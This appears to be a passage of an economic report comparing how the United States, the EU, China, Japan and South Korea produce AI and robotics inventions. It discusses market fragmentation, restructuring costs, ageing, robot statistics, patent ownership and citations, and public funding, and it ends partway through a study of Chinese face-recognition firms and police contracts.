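Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the best-known account of Europe's weakness in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. All six American companies then worth more than €1 trillion had started within the previous fifty years, a period in which nobody in the EU had built a company worth €100 billion from scratch. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

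Draghi puts much of the blame on fragmented markets. A start-up in Munich that sells AI to hospitals may need new contracts, legal advice and approvals before it can sell in France or Italy. An American start-up can reach a market of 340 million people with far fewer of these steps. Draghi counts about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He proposes a legal form that would let innovative companies operate under one set of rules throughout the EU.

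Fragmentation also makes venture capital scarcer, since investors want fast growth. By Draghi's figures, EU funds raised 5% of the world's venture capital and American funds raised 52%. A company that needs €500 million for its next stage often has to raise it in America, and may then move there.

Entrepreneurs evidently do not need a large home market to start an AI company. Britain left the EU's single market and still attracts more private AI investment than any EU country. Israel, with ten million people, had 64 newly funded AI companies in 2025, more per head than the United States. Without a large home market, however, a company may have to sell to an American buyer to grow, as the British AI company DeepMind did when Google bought it in 2014.

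A second explanation is that Europe is caught in what Fuest, Gros and colleagues, in *EU Innovation Policy*, call a "middle technology trap", in which the same companies, mostly carmakers and their suppliers, have dominated EU research for more than twenty years. These companies get good returns from improving engines and gearboxes, so they hire and train people for that work, which makes the next improvement cheaper. Software and biotechnology never build up the same base of expertise. In the United States, software and internet companies replaced carmakers as the largest research spenders.

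Europe's shortfall in business R&D relative to the United States lies entirely in technology, according to figures from Coste (2025), a French technology entrepreneur. In 2022, large American companies spent €300 billion on technology R&D, while large European companies spent €54 billion. In all other industries, European companies spent slightly more than American ones, €238 billion compared with €226 billion.

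Low government spending can't account for the gap either. In 2020 European governments funded €110 billion of R&D and the US government funded €150 billion. Fuest, Gros and colleagues, in *Reforming EU innovation policy*, consider this a similar effort relative to the size of each economy. This is one of the better arguments for the market explanation because it rules out the most obvious alternative.

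### The cost of failure

Coste and the economist Yann Coatanlem think the trap has a deeper cause in employment law. A large company that abandons a project has to dismiss or move the people who worked on it, and this costs far more in most of Europe than in America. *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2024) estimated that it costs about ten times more.

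Their next study had a larger sample and found a smaller gap. In *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, Coatanlem and Coste (2025) collected 250 restructuring plans from annual reports and other public records, and measured the cost per employee in months of average salary. It was 7 months in the United States and 31 in Germany, and Science|Business gives their figures for France and Italy as 38 and 52. At an average salary of €5,000 a month, closing a project with 1,000 people would cost €35 million at the American rate and €155 million at the German one.

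Coste illustrates the effect with an example in which a successful project is worth €80 million and a failed one loses the €10 million invested in it. In Europe, a failure also costs €17.5 million in restructuring. A company that tries five projects and succeeds with one gains €40 million in the United States (80 − 4 × 10) but loses €30 million in Europe (80 − 4 × 27.5).

With these numbers, an American company breaks even if one project in nine succeeds, while a European company needs about one in four. For a project with an 80% chance of success, such as a slightly better car engine, the expected gain is almost the same, at €62 million in the United States and €58.5 million in Europe. European managers who avoid AI and improve engines may therefore be making sensible decisions. This argument is close to Hall and Soskice's view that secure jobs favour incremental innovation, but adds estimates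 in euros.

Denmark and Switzerland offer a partial test because restructuring there costs only about three months' salary. Switzerland had 34 newly funded AI companies in 2025, or nearly four per million people. Germany and France had just over one per million and Italy had fewer than one, so the ranking fits the theory. But Switzerland also has one of Europe's best technical universities and a large Google engineering office, and either could explain the result. Denmark is not among the fifteen leading countries, but with six million people it would have needed almost the American rate to make the list.

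Coatanlem and Coste also report a strong negative correlation between restructuring costs and research in technology and biotechnology. But the correlation covers only a small number of countries, and countries such as Italy and the United States differ in many ways besides employment law, so it cannot show how much of the difference in research is due to that law. Their sample also includes only companies that went ahead with a restructuring, not those that found it too expensive and kept an unprofitable project going, so the true cost of European law could be higher than the estimates.

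The theory fits large companies best. It can explain why Volkswagen or Siemens never built an AI laboratory on Google's scale. It is less helpful in explaining why no European start-up grew into a company like OpenAI, because a small company that fails closes instead of restructuring. Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs*, an essay on a blog about the European economy, extends the argument to venture capital. Restructuring costs should lower the annual return on risky European investments by about four percentage points, and European venture funds did earn about five points less than American ones between 1998 and 2018. The match is suggestive, but small markets and a shortage of buyers for start-ups would also lower returns and could produce the same gap.

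### Large firms in Japan and South Korea

South Korea is evidence against the idea that AI invention depends on new firms. In 2025 it had only 59 newly funded AI companies, and its $1.8 billion of private AI investment was less than that of Belgium and Sweden combined. It still produced five notable models, about two-thirds as many per person as the United States. LG AI Research, part of a business group founded in the 1940s, made four of them with the group's own money.

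Korean law also makes it hard to dismiss regular employees, and courts allow mass layoffs only when the business urgently needs them. Yet half of Korean business research goes into electronics, where products become obsolete quickly. A business group may avoid the cost of failure by moving engineers from a failed project to another of its companies. If so, firms need some way to redeploy people, but it doesn't have to be easy dismissal.

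Japan has similar groups and similar job security but has had much less success in developing AI models. No Japanese model appears in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, and Japanese AI companies raised $1.1 billion that year. Japanese capital is available for AI, so a lack of money does not explain the difference. SoftBank, the largest Japanese investor in the field, found better opportunities abroad and is one of the main backers of Stargate, the American data centre venture that plans to spend up to $500 billion.

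Japan's large manufacturers may have had less reason than LG to build language models, since they put most of their research into cars and machines. A skilled engineer who leaves Toyota for a start-up also gives up seniority that is hard to recover elsewhere, which makes new firms expensive to staff. Neither effect has been measured for AI. Still, the contrast with South Korea suggests that large established firms can lead in AI when their owners decide to, and that a shortage of start-ups matters more when they do not.

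### The public science behind private models

Critics of the market account object that private companies built on work that taxpayers had funded. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network. Their margin of victory persuaded much of the industry to take neural networks seriously. Canadian public bodies had supported one of the three, Geoffrey Hinton, during years when few companies cared about the method. Google bought the group's start-up in 2013, and another of the three, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI.

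This history supports the critics on where the technology came from. But the researchers published their method, so a company in Paris or Tokyo could have used it as easily as one in California. Canada paid for the research, but American firms built most of the products. Public science can explain why modern AI exists without explaining why American companies got so far ahead with it.

Countries can share research papers more easily than they can share researchers. The United States has long hired researchers whom other countries paid to educate, but Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. If publicly trained people matter as much as the critics believe, this loss should start to hurt American companies within a few years, however much capital they have.

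Some advocates of the market explanation accept much of this objection. Fuest and colleagues blame Europe's lag on its private sector, but they also want better public programmes. Their "gold standard" is the American ARPA model, in which government agencies give expert managers money for high-risk projects.

### Private firms in China

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and very different origins. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, while the phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025. In June 2026 the food delivery company Meituan released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks it was one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Usage there depends on price as well as quality, but Meituan would have been unlikely to get that far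 in an industry closed to newcomers.

This supports the general claim that competing firms drive AI invention, since the claim holds even in a country usually described as state-led. But it also makes the claim much less useful for explaining why countries differ. If competing private firms build the best models in both China and the United States, private ownership cannot explain the American lead. Other possible explanations include the amount of capital, access to chips and the size of firms' markets.

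Privately owned developers can still depend on the state. A Chinese developer may have a guidance fund among its shareholders, train on public computers and sell to state-owned enterprises. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a US congressional committee that Beijing's national programmes aim mainly to spread the use of AI. If he is right, firms choose which models to build, and the state mainly promotes their use.

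Whether universities or companies appear to lead AI invention in China depends on what one counts. Z.ai's founders, for example, came from a university with hundreds of AI patents, but its models are counted as a company's work. Chinese universities hold many of the country's AI patents, while companies build nearly all of its best-known models. In the United States, companies dominate both. The contrast between state and market is therefore much larger in patents than in models.

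## The case that industrial structure and demand come first

Officials and private investors can only back ideas that engineers can develop and somebody wants to buy. Some economists therefore explain what a country invents by what it already makes. On this view, Germany and Japan invent robots because they have car factories, the United States invents language models because its largest companies sell software and advertising, and research policy changes these patterns only slightly.

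Part of the argument is that companies build on what they already know. A company that makes electric motors already understands much of what goes into a robot's joints. Several of Japan's robot makers started with related products. Yaskawa made motors, and Fanuc made numerical controls, the electronics that guide machine tools. Economists call this relatedness, and in many countries they have found that regions tend to enter new fields close to their old ones. The same process can be a problem, as in the "middle technology trap" that Fuest and colleagues describe in Europe.

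The rest of the argument is that expensive labour creates demand for automation. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year, including its purchase price, and does the work of one welder. A factory that pays each welder $15,000 a year will not buy it, but one that pays $40,000 will save $20,000 a year by doing so. If many welders retire and few young people replace them, wages rise, more factories buy robots, and inventors have a larger market.

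### Ageing and automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested the demand argument. They reasoned that workers up to about age 55 do most manual production work, so an ageing workforce leaves too few workers for the jobs that industrial robots can do.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55 between 1990 and 2025, using a forecast for 2025. The forecast matters because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a company buying one in 2014 had to think about the workforce of the 2020s. The ratio rises by 0.51 in Germany and 0.28 in the United States. They compared this change with the growth in robots per thousand industrial workers in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, allowing for differences in region, income, population, schooling and initial age structure.

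Countries that aged faster added more robots. In the main estimate, a country whose ratio rises by an extra 0.2, slightly less than the difference between Germany and the United States, adds about 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year (0.73 × 0.2). Over 21 years, that adds up to about three robots per thousand workers, half the gap in robots between the two countries. Ageing by itself accounts for 35% of the variation in robot adoption among the 60 countries.

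Technology could also affect ageing, for example if a country with booming factories attracts young immigrants. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption is unlikely to have influenced. The estimated effect of ageing on robot adoption rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78. When they gave more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors, ageing explained about 80% of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States. Ageing before 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, which makes it less likely that some permanent national trait explains both.

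They found a similar pattern within the United States in the locations of robot integrators, the companies that install and maintain robots. About 20% of local labour markets had an integrator, and an extra rise of 0.1 in the ageing ratio made a market about 6.5 percentage points more likely to have one. Integrators are an indirect sign of robot use, but this is some of the best evidence for the demand explanation because these markets all have the same national institutions.

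South Korea aged fastest in the sample and added the most robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether it drove the result, and the estimates shrank in some versions but remained significant. The main estimate excludes Japan, the country people most often associate with ageing and robots, because its robot figures included other machinery until 2000.

Japan does appear in the results on exports and patents. An extra rise of 0.2 in the ageing ratio roughly doubles a country's robot exports relative to its other exports of machinery and parts. It also raises robot patents by 24% relative to all US patents granted to the country's applicants. This increase is about half the gap between Germany and the United States.

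The patent result is less secure than the others. When Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for the size of each country's manufacturing sector and its total number of patents, the estimate based on birth rates fell by more than a third and was no longer clearly different from zero. It did hold up among OECD members. Ageing countries often have large manufacturing sectors, so it is hard to tell whether their inventors are responding to a shortage of workers or building on local manufacturing expertise.

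Acemoglu and Restrepo found no positive link between ageing and patents on computers or software. Ageing may help to explain why Germany, Japan and South Korea invent robots, but it does not explain who invents new machine learning methods.

They also found more robot adoption in countries with stronger unions and job protection, presumably because these raise the cost of labour. Coatanlem and Coste blame job protection for Europe's weakness in risky research. Both could be right, since a German carmaker that finds it expensive to hire and dismiss people has reason to buy robots and to avoid starting an AI laboratory.

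### Factories and robots in the five economies

Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the economy in China and South Korea, a fifth in Japan, 15% in the EU and 10% in the United States. The newest robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, are in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The table's EU total is an estimate based on IFR's *Germany Installed 41 Percent of the EU's Industrial Robots* (2026), which counts 24,842 new robots in Germany. The robots-per-worker figures come from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*.

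| | China | United States | European Union | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing as share of GDP (approximate) | 25% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 60,600 | 36,200 | 30,000 |
| Change from 2024 | +20% | +12% | −11% | −19% | −1% |
| Robots installed per million people, 2025 | 250 | 110 | 130 | 290 | 580 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 | 231 | 446 | 1,220 |

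China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, but it has about half as many robots per manufacturing worker as the United States. Earlier figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) put China far ahead, at 470 robots per 10,000 workers. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, traced the error to an official count of workers that missed many private-company employees. IFR has since adopted updated Chinese data. In its ranking for 2025, South Korea, Singapore and Germany have the most robots per worker, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. Sweden is fifth, ahead of the United States, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

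Robot use in a country's factories is a poor guide to how much AI its people invent. South Korea fits the industrial explanation well, with the most robots per worker and the most AI patents per person, but Germany does not. Germany and Japan have almost the same number of robots per 10,000 workers (449 and 446), yet Japan was granted more than three times as many AI patents per person in 2024. The United States had more AI patents per person than either, with fewer robots per worker.

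For inventors of robots, the total number of customers probably matters more than the number of robots per worker, and China has a very large advantage in customers. Three industries bought 72% of its new robots in 2025. Electronics makers bought 96,400, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026). Sales to carmakers rose by 38%, while sales to food and drink companies fell by 37% and sales to textile makers by 92%. A Chinese inventor with a better way to assemble phones or weld car bodies has many possible buyers nearby.

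A large market does not guarantee a local robot industry, however. The United States overtook Japan in 2025 to become the second-largest buyer of industrial robots, but Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* notes that it relies heavily on imports from Japan and Europe. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a count of one major robot producer headquartered in the United States, compared with six each in Germany and Japan. Much of the American demand went to foreign companies, which had more experience.

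Ageing also doesn't predict robot sales in a single year. Japan has the oldest population of the five, yet its installations fell by 19% in 2025, while installations in the younger United States rose. Companies buy robots when they build or refit factories, so annual figures follow investment cycles. In South Korea, for instance, IFR expects new car plants to raise demand in 2027.

### Who patents robots, and for what

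Japan led the world in robot patents in the 1980s and 1990s, when its car and electronics companies were the largest users of robots. China then rose quickly. It passed the United States in 2009 but did not lead the world until 2015, so another country, presumably Japan, was ahead in between. These dates come from Abdulla (2021), *China's Robotics Patent Landscape*, which counts patent families with at least one granted patent, assigns each to the country of the first application, and leaves out utility models.

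This timing fits the demand explanation, since China became the world's largest market for industrial robots in 2013, but the identity of the inventors fits it less well. Abdulla found that the 25 organisations with the most robot patents were mainly companies in most leading countries, but in China the great majority were universities. If factory owners' needs were driving invention, one would expect robot makers and their customers to file most of the patents. South Korea's leading filers also include many universities, even though its business groups both make and use robots.

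Abdulla found that only about 5% of Chinese robot patents were also published abroad, compared with roughly half of American and Japanese ones. The size of the Chinese market could explain the gap, since an inventor who expects to sell only in China has no reason to pay for protection in Germany. Sceptics can point instead to the subsidies that once rewarded filing at home, but China also offered larger payments for international patents, and these did not produce many.

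The uses of patented robots also vary, broadly in line with each country's industries. Chinese patents lean towards industrial robots. South Korean patents lean towards consumer robots, and the appliance makers Samsung and LG both sell robot vacuum cleaners. Japanese inventors are strong in vision and control, which let a robot arm find a part and handle it precisely. Physical components, control systems and industrial robots are still among the largest categories in most countries, so these are differences of emphasis.

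South Korea and Japan also focus more of their research on robotics. They are the only leading countries in Abdulla's comparison where it makes up at least 1% of research papers.

AI has become a larger part of robot invention. Guidetti and colleagues cite growth of about 55% a year in patent applications for AI in robotics and control between 2013 and 2016, which almost quadrupled the number. In China, patents on speech, computer vision and AI for robots grew especially fast in the 2010s, from a low base. Welding robots have little use for speech recognition, so some of this growth probably came from China's internet and AI companies rather than its factories.

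A ranking from January 2026 shows how much the choice of patents matters. The Japanese magazine Nikkei Business and an American patent-data company scored organisations on their patents in physical AI. Seo (2026), in *China leads the world in physical AI patent competitiveness*, reports that they gave each organisation a total based on the number and quality of its valid patents in robotics, machine learning and AI. The top ten were:

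| Rank | Organisation | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu | China | 4,126 |
| 2 | Huawei | China | 3,645 |
| 3 | Tencent | China | 3,043 |
| 4 | Samsung Electronics | South Korea | 2,734 |
| 5 | Nvidia | United States | 2,154 |
| 6 | Ping An Insurance | China | 1,891 |
| 7 | Intel | United States | 1,543 |
| 8 | LG Electronics | South Korea | 1,393 |
| 9 | Alphabet | United States | 1,325 |
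| 10 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 835 |

China also came first among countries, narrowly ahead of the United States. The highest-placed Japanese company was the robot maker Fanuc, in 13th place.

Nikkei concluded that competition in machinery, where Japan has been strong, is shifting towards AI. If so, knowing how to build robots may be worth less than it was, which would weaken the industrial explanation. But Nikkei's score adds machine-learning patents to robot patents, so an organisation can rank highly without inventing robots, which is probably why an insurance company came sixth. The ranking is better evidence of who holds valuable AI patents in general than of who leads in robots.

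### How far governments made the factories

Critics of the industrial explanation object that governments helped create the industries it starts from. In China, for example, Made in China 2025 aimed to win most of the country's robot market for Chinese companies, and from the mid-2010s manufacturing provinces such as Guangdong subsidised firms' robot purchases. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese brands have supplied more than half of the robots installed in the country since 2024. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the latest five-year plan goes further by directing AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth.

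IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success in modernising its industry to the national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Popa points out that IFR's members include robot makers and that Heffner is also an executive at one of them, Teradyne Robotics, so this is an interested party's opinion. IFR also expects ageing and labour shortages to keep Chinese demand for robots growing, so it offers both policy and labour supply as explanations without separating their effects.

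The timing suggests that Made in China 2025 does not deserve most of the credit. China was already the largest market for robots two years before the strategy, and its robot patents had passed the American total well before that. Earlier policy may have helped, since a state research programme had funded work on robots from 1986. In 2025 foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27% and Chinese suppliers' by 15%, which also suggests that buyers want robots whoever makes them.

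Even China's labour shortage is partly the result of policy. The government limited most urban couples to one child from around 1980 until 2015, which reduced the number of young workers entering factories from about 2000. Demography and the state are therefore not entirely separate causes, although officials did not adopt the policy to promote automation.

In Japan, private companies were making and buying industrial robots before the government made them cheaper to buy. Kawasaki licensed robot technology from the American company Unimation in 1968, when Japanese manufacturers were struggling to find enough workers, and carmakers became early customers. Japan admitted few foreign workers, unlike West Germany, so its factories had fewer alternatives to automation. In 1980 the government gave companies extra tax relief on advanced robots, and a state bank lent money at low interest to a new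 leasing company, which let small firms rent robots they could not afford to buy. Unlike the Fifth Generation project two years later, this policy helped customers get a product that already worked.

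## The case that AI invention is organised across borders

Kawasaki brought American robot technology to Japan under a licence from Unimation, and South Korea's memory chip industry began with a design from Micron. Some economists think such cases suggest that the nation is the wrong unit for explaining invention. A researcher may study in Delhi, join a company in California whose chips come from Taiwan, and publish a method that a developer in Hangzhou uses a month later. On this view, it is more useful to ask how the whole field works than which country invented the method.

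### Sectoral and global systems

*Sectoral systems of innovation and production* (Malerba, 2002) defines a sectoral system as a set of products together with everyone who helps to create, make and sell them, including firms, universities, banks and government agencies. Each sector has its own knowledge, technologies and customers, which shape how people in it innovate. Patent research supported this, finding that the dominance of leading innovators and the rate at which new ones appeared varied widely between sectors but were similar for the same sector in different countries. If AI follows that pattern, a language-model company in Beijing should innovate more like one in San Francisco than like a Chinese steelmaker.

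Malerba still saw a role for nations in innovation. New innovators were rarer in Germany and Japan than in the United States and Britain, and he thought that a country's institutions favour the sectors suited to those institutions.

In *Global Innovation Systems*, Binz and Truffer (2017) do not take national boundaries as their starting point. They argue that an innovation needs four resources: knowledge, investment, access to markets, and legitimacy, meaning that users and officials accept the technology. Each resource may come from different people in different places, and somebody, such as a multinational company or an international standards body, has to connect them. Their later chapter, *The Governance of Global Innovation Systems* (2020), criticises researchers for treating countries as "containers" of innovation.

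Borders matter more in some industries than in others. The 2017 framework predicts which ones based on whether people can write the relevant knowledge down or have to learn it through practice, and whether one product can sell everywhere or has to fit each place.

| | One product sells everywhere | Product has to fit each place |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge comes mainly from science | "Footloose": solar panels, software coding | Tied to local markets: carbon capture, hospitals, insurance |
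| Knowledge comes mainly from practice | Tied to places of production: cars, clothing | Tied to place in both respects: wind power, luxury watches |

American and Japanese companies pioneered solar panels but lost their lead once Chinese firms could get the knowledge, equipment and capital from abroad. In wind power, where designers learned from local users and craftsmen, most new turbine designs still come from early centres such as Denmark and Germany. By the same reasoning, a general language model should not be tied to any one place, while AI for hospitals has to satisfy each country's doctors and regulators. Robots fall somewhere in between, because their software moves easily across borders but engineers learn much of the mechanical work in factories.

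China's rapid progress in language models looks much like the solar case. But solar invention spread until no region dominated it, whereas the United States and China still produce most notable AI models. A country gains little from a published method if it cannot afford the computing power to apply it. Binz and Truffer also chose their industries as illustrations and left a proper test of their argument to others.

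### Who owns AI patents

Invention crosses borders most obviously through multinational companies. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that multinationals make up 23% of the firms with AI patents but hold 56% of the patents. They average about 20 each, compared with fewer than 5 for national firms. The paper does not explain how it identifies multinationals, and a company with offices in many countries may still do all its AI research at home.

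A better test is whether the company that applies for a patent is in a different country from its parent company. The paper traces each applicant to its parent, defined as the company that owns more than half of it. The EU figures below add up the member states' figures, so they probably count some joint patents twice.

| AI patents granted, 2010–2023 | By applicant's country | By parent company's country | Change |
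|---|---|---|---|
| China | 220,463 | 207,678 | −6% |
| United States | 80,371 | 76,676 | −5% |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 38,285 | +1% |
| Japan | 36,436 | 38,976 | +7% |
| European Union | 17,021 | 17,839 | +5% |
| Cayman Islands | 1,753 | 11,862 | +577% |

Tracing ownership greatly increases the patent total only for the Cayman Islands, a tax haven with hardly any AI research. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all have holding companies there, so most of the extra patents are probably Chinese work under a foreign legal address. Elsewhere, totals change by at most 7%. The EU gains slightly, which is surprising because European politicians often worry about foreign control of technology.

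These figures probably understate how international the work is. If an American company's laboratory in Zurich makes an invention and head office files the patent, the invention is counted under the United States in both columns. The inventors' addresses would show that the work was done in Switzerland, but the paper does not use them.

### A gravity model of citations

Economists have long noticed that trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them, much like gravity. *Owning the Intelligence* applies this idea to patent citations, treating each citation as a sign that knowledge has moved from the cited country to the citing one.

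The researchers counted citations to AI patents for each pair of countries in each year. They then looked for the combination of national and shared characteristics that best predicted the counts. With the main estimates filled in, the full model is:

expected citations = exp(constant + 0.77 × ln(citing country's AI patents) + 0.61 × ln(cited country's AI patents) − 0.10 × ln(distance) + other terms)

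The other terms include language, religion, trade agreements, income, R&D spending and EU membership. Many pairs of countries have no citations between them, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which predicts the counts rather than their logarithms. They added the variables in stages to see which effects remained.

| Change | Effect on citations, simplest model | Effect on citations, full model |
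|---|---|---|
| Distance doubles | −34% | −7% |
| The countries share an official language | +74% | +56% |
| Citing country's AI patents double | – | +70% |
| Cited country's AI patents double | – | +53% |
| Both countries are in the EU | – | −30%, not statistically significant |

Distance seems to matter a great deal until the model controls for each country's number of AI patents. The researchers conclude that technological capability drives the flow of knowledge and geography is secondary. Their results barely changed when they used only country pairs with at least one citation.

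Much of the capability effect, however, simply reflects how many patents each country has. If inventors chose AI patents to cite at random, a country with twice as many patents would make and receive about twice as many citations, an increase of 100%. The estimated increases of 70% and 53% are smaller, so they do not show that strong AI countries are especially good at absorbing or spreading knowledge. The full model, unlike the simplest one, also has no separate adjustment for each country, so national practices, such as how many earlier patents an applicant has to list, could distort the estimates.

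The evidence that specialisation matters is weaker still. The researchers measured how similar two countries' AI patents are by taking the smaller of the two countries' shares in each technical class and adding these up. If one country has 60% of its patents in computing and 40% in vehicles, and another has 80% and 20%, the overlap is 80% (60 + 20). As the model's equation is written, going from no overlap to complete overlap would raise citations by only 6%.

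### Whether Europe is one system

The data show no sign that EU countries draw on each other's AI inventions more than their size, location and patenting would predict. However, the estimate for EU membership is too imprecise to rule out an effect, with a margin of error running from about 65% fewer citations to 40% more. It also covers only what membership adds beyond a trade agreement, because all EU members share one and the model accounts for trade agreements separately.

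The paper's raw citation counts show where each economy's patents look for AI knowledge. The shares below cover only citations within the five economies.

| Citing patents from | Cite their own economy | Cite the United States | Cite China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 73% | 17% | – |
| United States | 80% | – | 3% |
| Japan | 51% | 34% | 4% |
| South Korea | 44% | 34% | 5% |
| European Union | 21% | 59% | 5% |

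European patents cite American AI patents almost three times as often as European ones. They still cite European patents more than Europe's share would predict, since EU applicants hold only about 4% of the five economies' AI patents but receive 21% of European citations. Some of that preference may come from inventors citing patents from their own country, such as Germans citing Germans, but the totals do not separate these citations from those between European countries.

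In AI invention, "Europe" is closer to an average of national systems, dominated by Germany, than to a single system. This average can hide large differences between countries. According to Stanford HAI, Denmark's AI patents overlap only 52% with American ones because so many concern wind power, while the overlap for the EU as a whole is around 80%. Europe looks more like a single system in regulation, where the AI Act covers every EU member state.

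### Researchers and chips

The United States has about 220,500 AI authors and inventors, more than four times as many as India, which ranks second in Stanford HAI's data. Immigrants have long been part of that workforce, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017. It had already fallen about 45% before the most recent year, so recent policy cannot explain the whole decline.

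A separate measure subtracts departures of AI researchers from arrivals. On a twelve-month average, the American net gain fell from 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at 17, and Canada, which had gained researchers around 2020, had a net loss of 7. The idea that AI researchers move freely across borders therefore fits 2022 better than 2025.

These data leave out people working in China, so they cannot show how many Chinese researchers now stay at home or return from America, the movement that matters most for comparing the two countries.

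Computing hardware is even harder to assign to one nation. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. American companies design most of these chips. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but a long production stoppage in Taiwan would still disrupt AI development in all five economies.

This is good evidence that no country has a complete AI industry of its own, but it does little to explain why countries differ. European and American developers rely on the same chipmaker, yet American developers release a far larger number of notable models.

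### Why borders still matter

The chip industry also shows how governments can use international ties against each other. Lundvall and Rikap (2022), in *China's catching-up in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nobody can make advanced chips without American design technology, which lets the US government block sales to China. In 2020 it forced chipmakers to stop supplying the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Lundvall and Rikap cite a 2020 estimate that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would need at least a decade to catch up with TSMC. Chinese developers have since found ways to work with less access to foreign chips. Meituan, for example, trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips.

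Lundvall and Rikap accept that large companies organise research across borders. They call the network of universities, suppliers and smaller firms around a dominant company a "corporate innovation system", and argue that these systems grow together with national innovation systems. China's Great Firewall of internet controls kept foreign companies out of much of the market and left its customers and data to Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Strict financial rules delayed the launch of eBay's PayPal in China, which helped Alibaba's payment service, Alipay. But $82 million from investors including Japan's SoftBank also helped Alibaba beat eBay, so the company benefited from both national protection and foreign money.

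China's experience with foreign carmakers and telecoms companies is stronger evidence that innovation is organised nationally. From 1979 the government invited foreign companies into joint ventures with state-owned enterprises, hoping to acquire their technology. The foreign partners shared little of it, and state managers had little reason to develop their own. In 2006 the government turned to "indigenous innovation" and became more selective about foreign investment. Foreign technology existed throughout, but how much Chinese firms learned from it depended partly on Chinese policy.

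This history cannot show that China's AI companies needed protection to succeed. South Korea's Naver, for instance, grew into a large internet company in a much more open market. Still, governments everywhere fund universities, write employment law and decide who gets a visa. Some have also recently tried to make their AI industries less dependent on foreigners, including China through its push for self-reliance and South Korea through its foundation model contest. Governments can also try to shape international rules for national ends. In *Strategic technology competition revisited*, Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin use China's national innovation system to explain why China wants to set global AI standards.

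### Whether American and Chinese research is separating

Patents show no separation between American and Chinese invention so far. Fang and colleagues find that citations between the two countries' patents have increased, and that Chinese inventors rely more on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work. *Owning the Intelligence* counts about 138,000 citations from Chinese patents to American AI patents, and about 26,000 from American patents to Chinese ones. The two countries' AI patents also have a 78% overlap in technical classes.

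Citations are a poor test of separation, although Fang and colleagues interpret their growth as continued integration. Citations tend to rise whenever both countries file more patents. They also appear late, because a patent granted in 2023 often describes work done before the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. An engineer in Shenzhen who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still read and cite Nvidia's patents. The overlap is also a poor test, because two groups can work on the same problems without any contact.

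China and the United States could therefore be separating in hardware and hiring while their engineers still read each other's published work. American engineers can also download Chinese open-weight models and build on them without citing a patent, so patent citations would not capture one of the most direct ways knowledge now moves from China to the United States.

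## Does public money lead firms to invent more AI?

Governments that want a stronger domestic AI industry usually start by funding it. Supporters of state coordination expect this to produce inventions that firms would not otherwise have made, while supporters of the market expect firms to take the money for work they would have done anyway, or to move engineers away from better projects. Economists call it crowding in when public spending raises private research spending, and crowding out when public spending displaces private research spending.

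Officials often subsidise firms that already look promising or are in trouble, so comparing subsidised firms with others does not show whether the money led to more invention. A convincing study has to examine firms, industries or researchers that received more public support for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### Data from police contracts

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that make face recognition software. Training this software takes huge numbers of images, which Chinese police forces collect from street cameras. A company that wins a police contract can train its algorithms on that video, then use those algorithms in a commercial product, such as software that follows shoppers around a store. But police work takes up engineers' time, so a contract could reduce a company's commercial output.

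Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 companies, of which about 1,100 won government contracts between 2013 and 2019. They called a police contract data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-poor if it had fewer. They then counted the software products that each company registered with the industry ministry before and after its first police contract, using a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

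This triple-difference design combines three comparisons: before and after the contract, between companies that have a contract and those still to win one, and between data-rich and data-poor contracts. The table shows the estimated change in a company's total number of products three years after the contract.

| First police contract | Commercial products | Government products |
|---|---|---|
| Data-poor | +5.8 | +5.6 |
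| Data-rich | +7.7 | +8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

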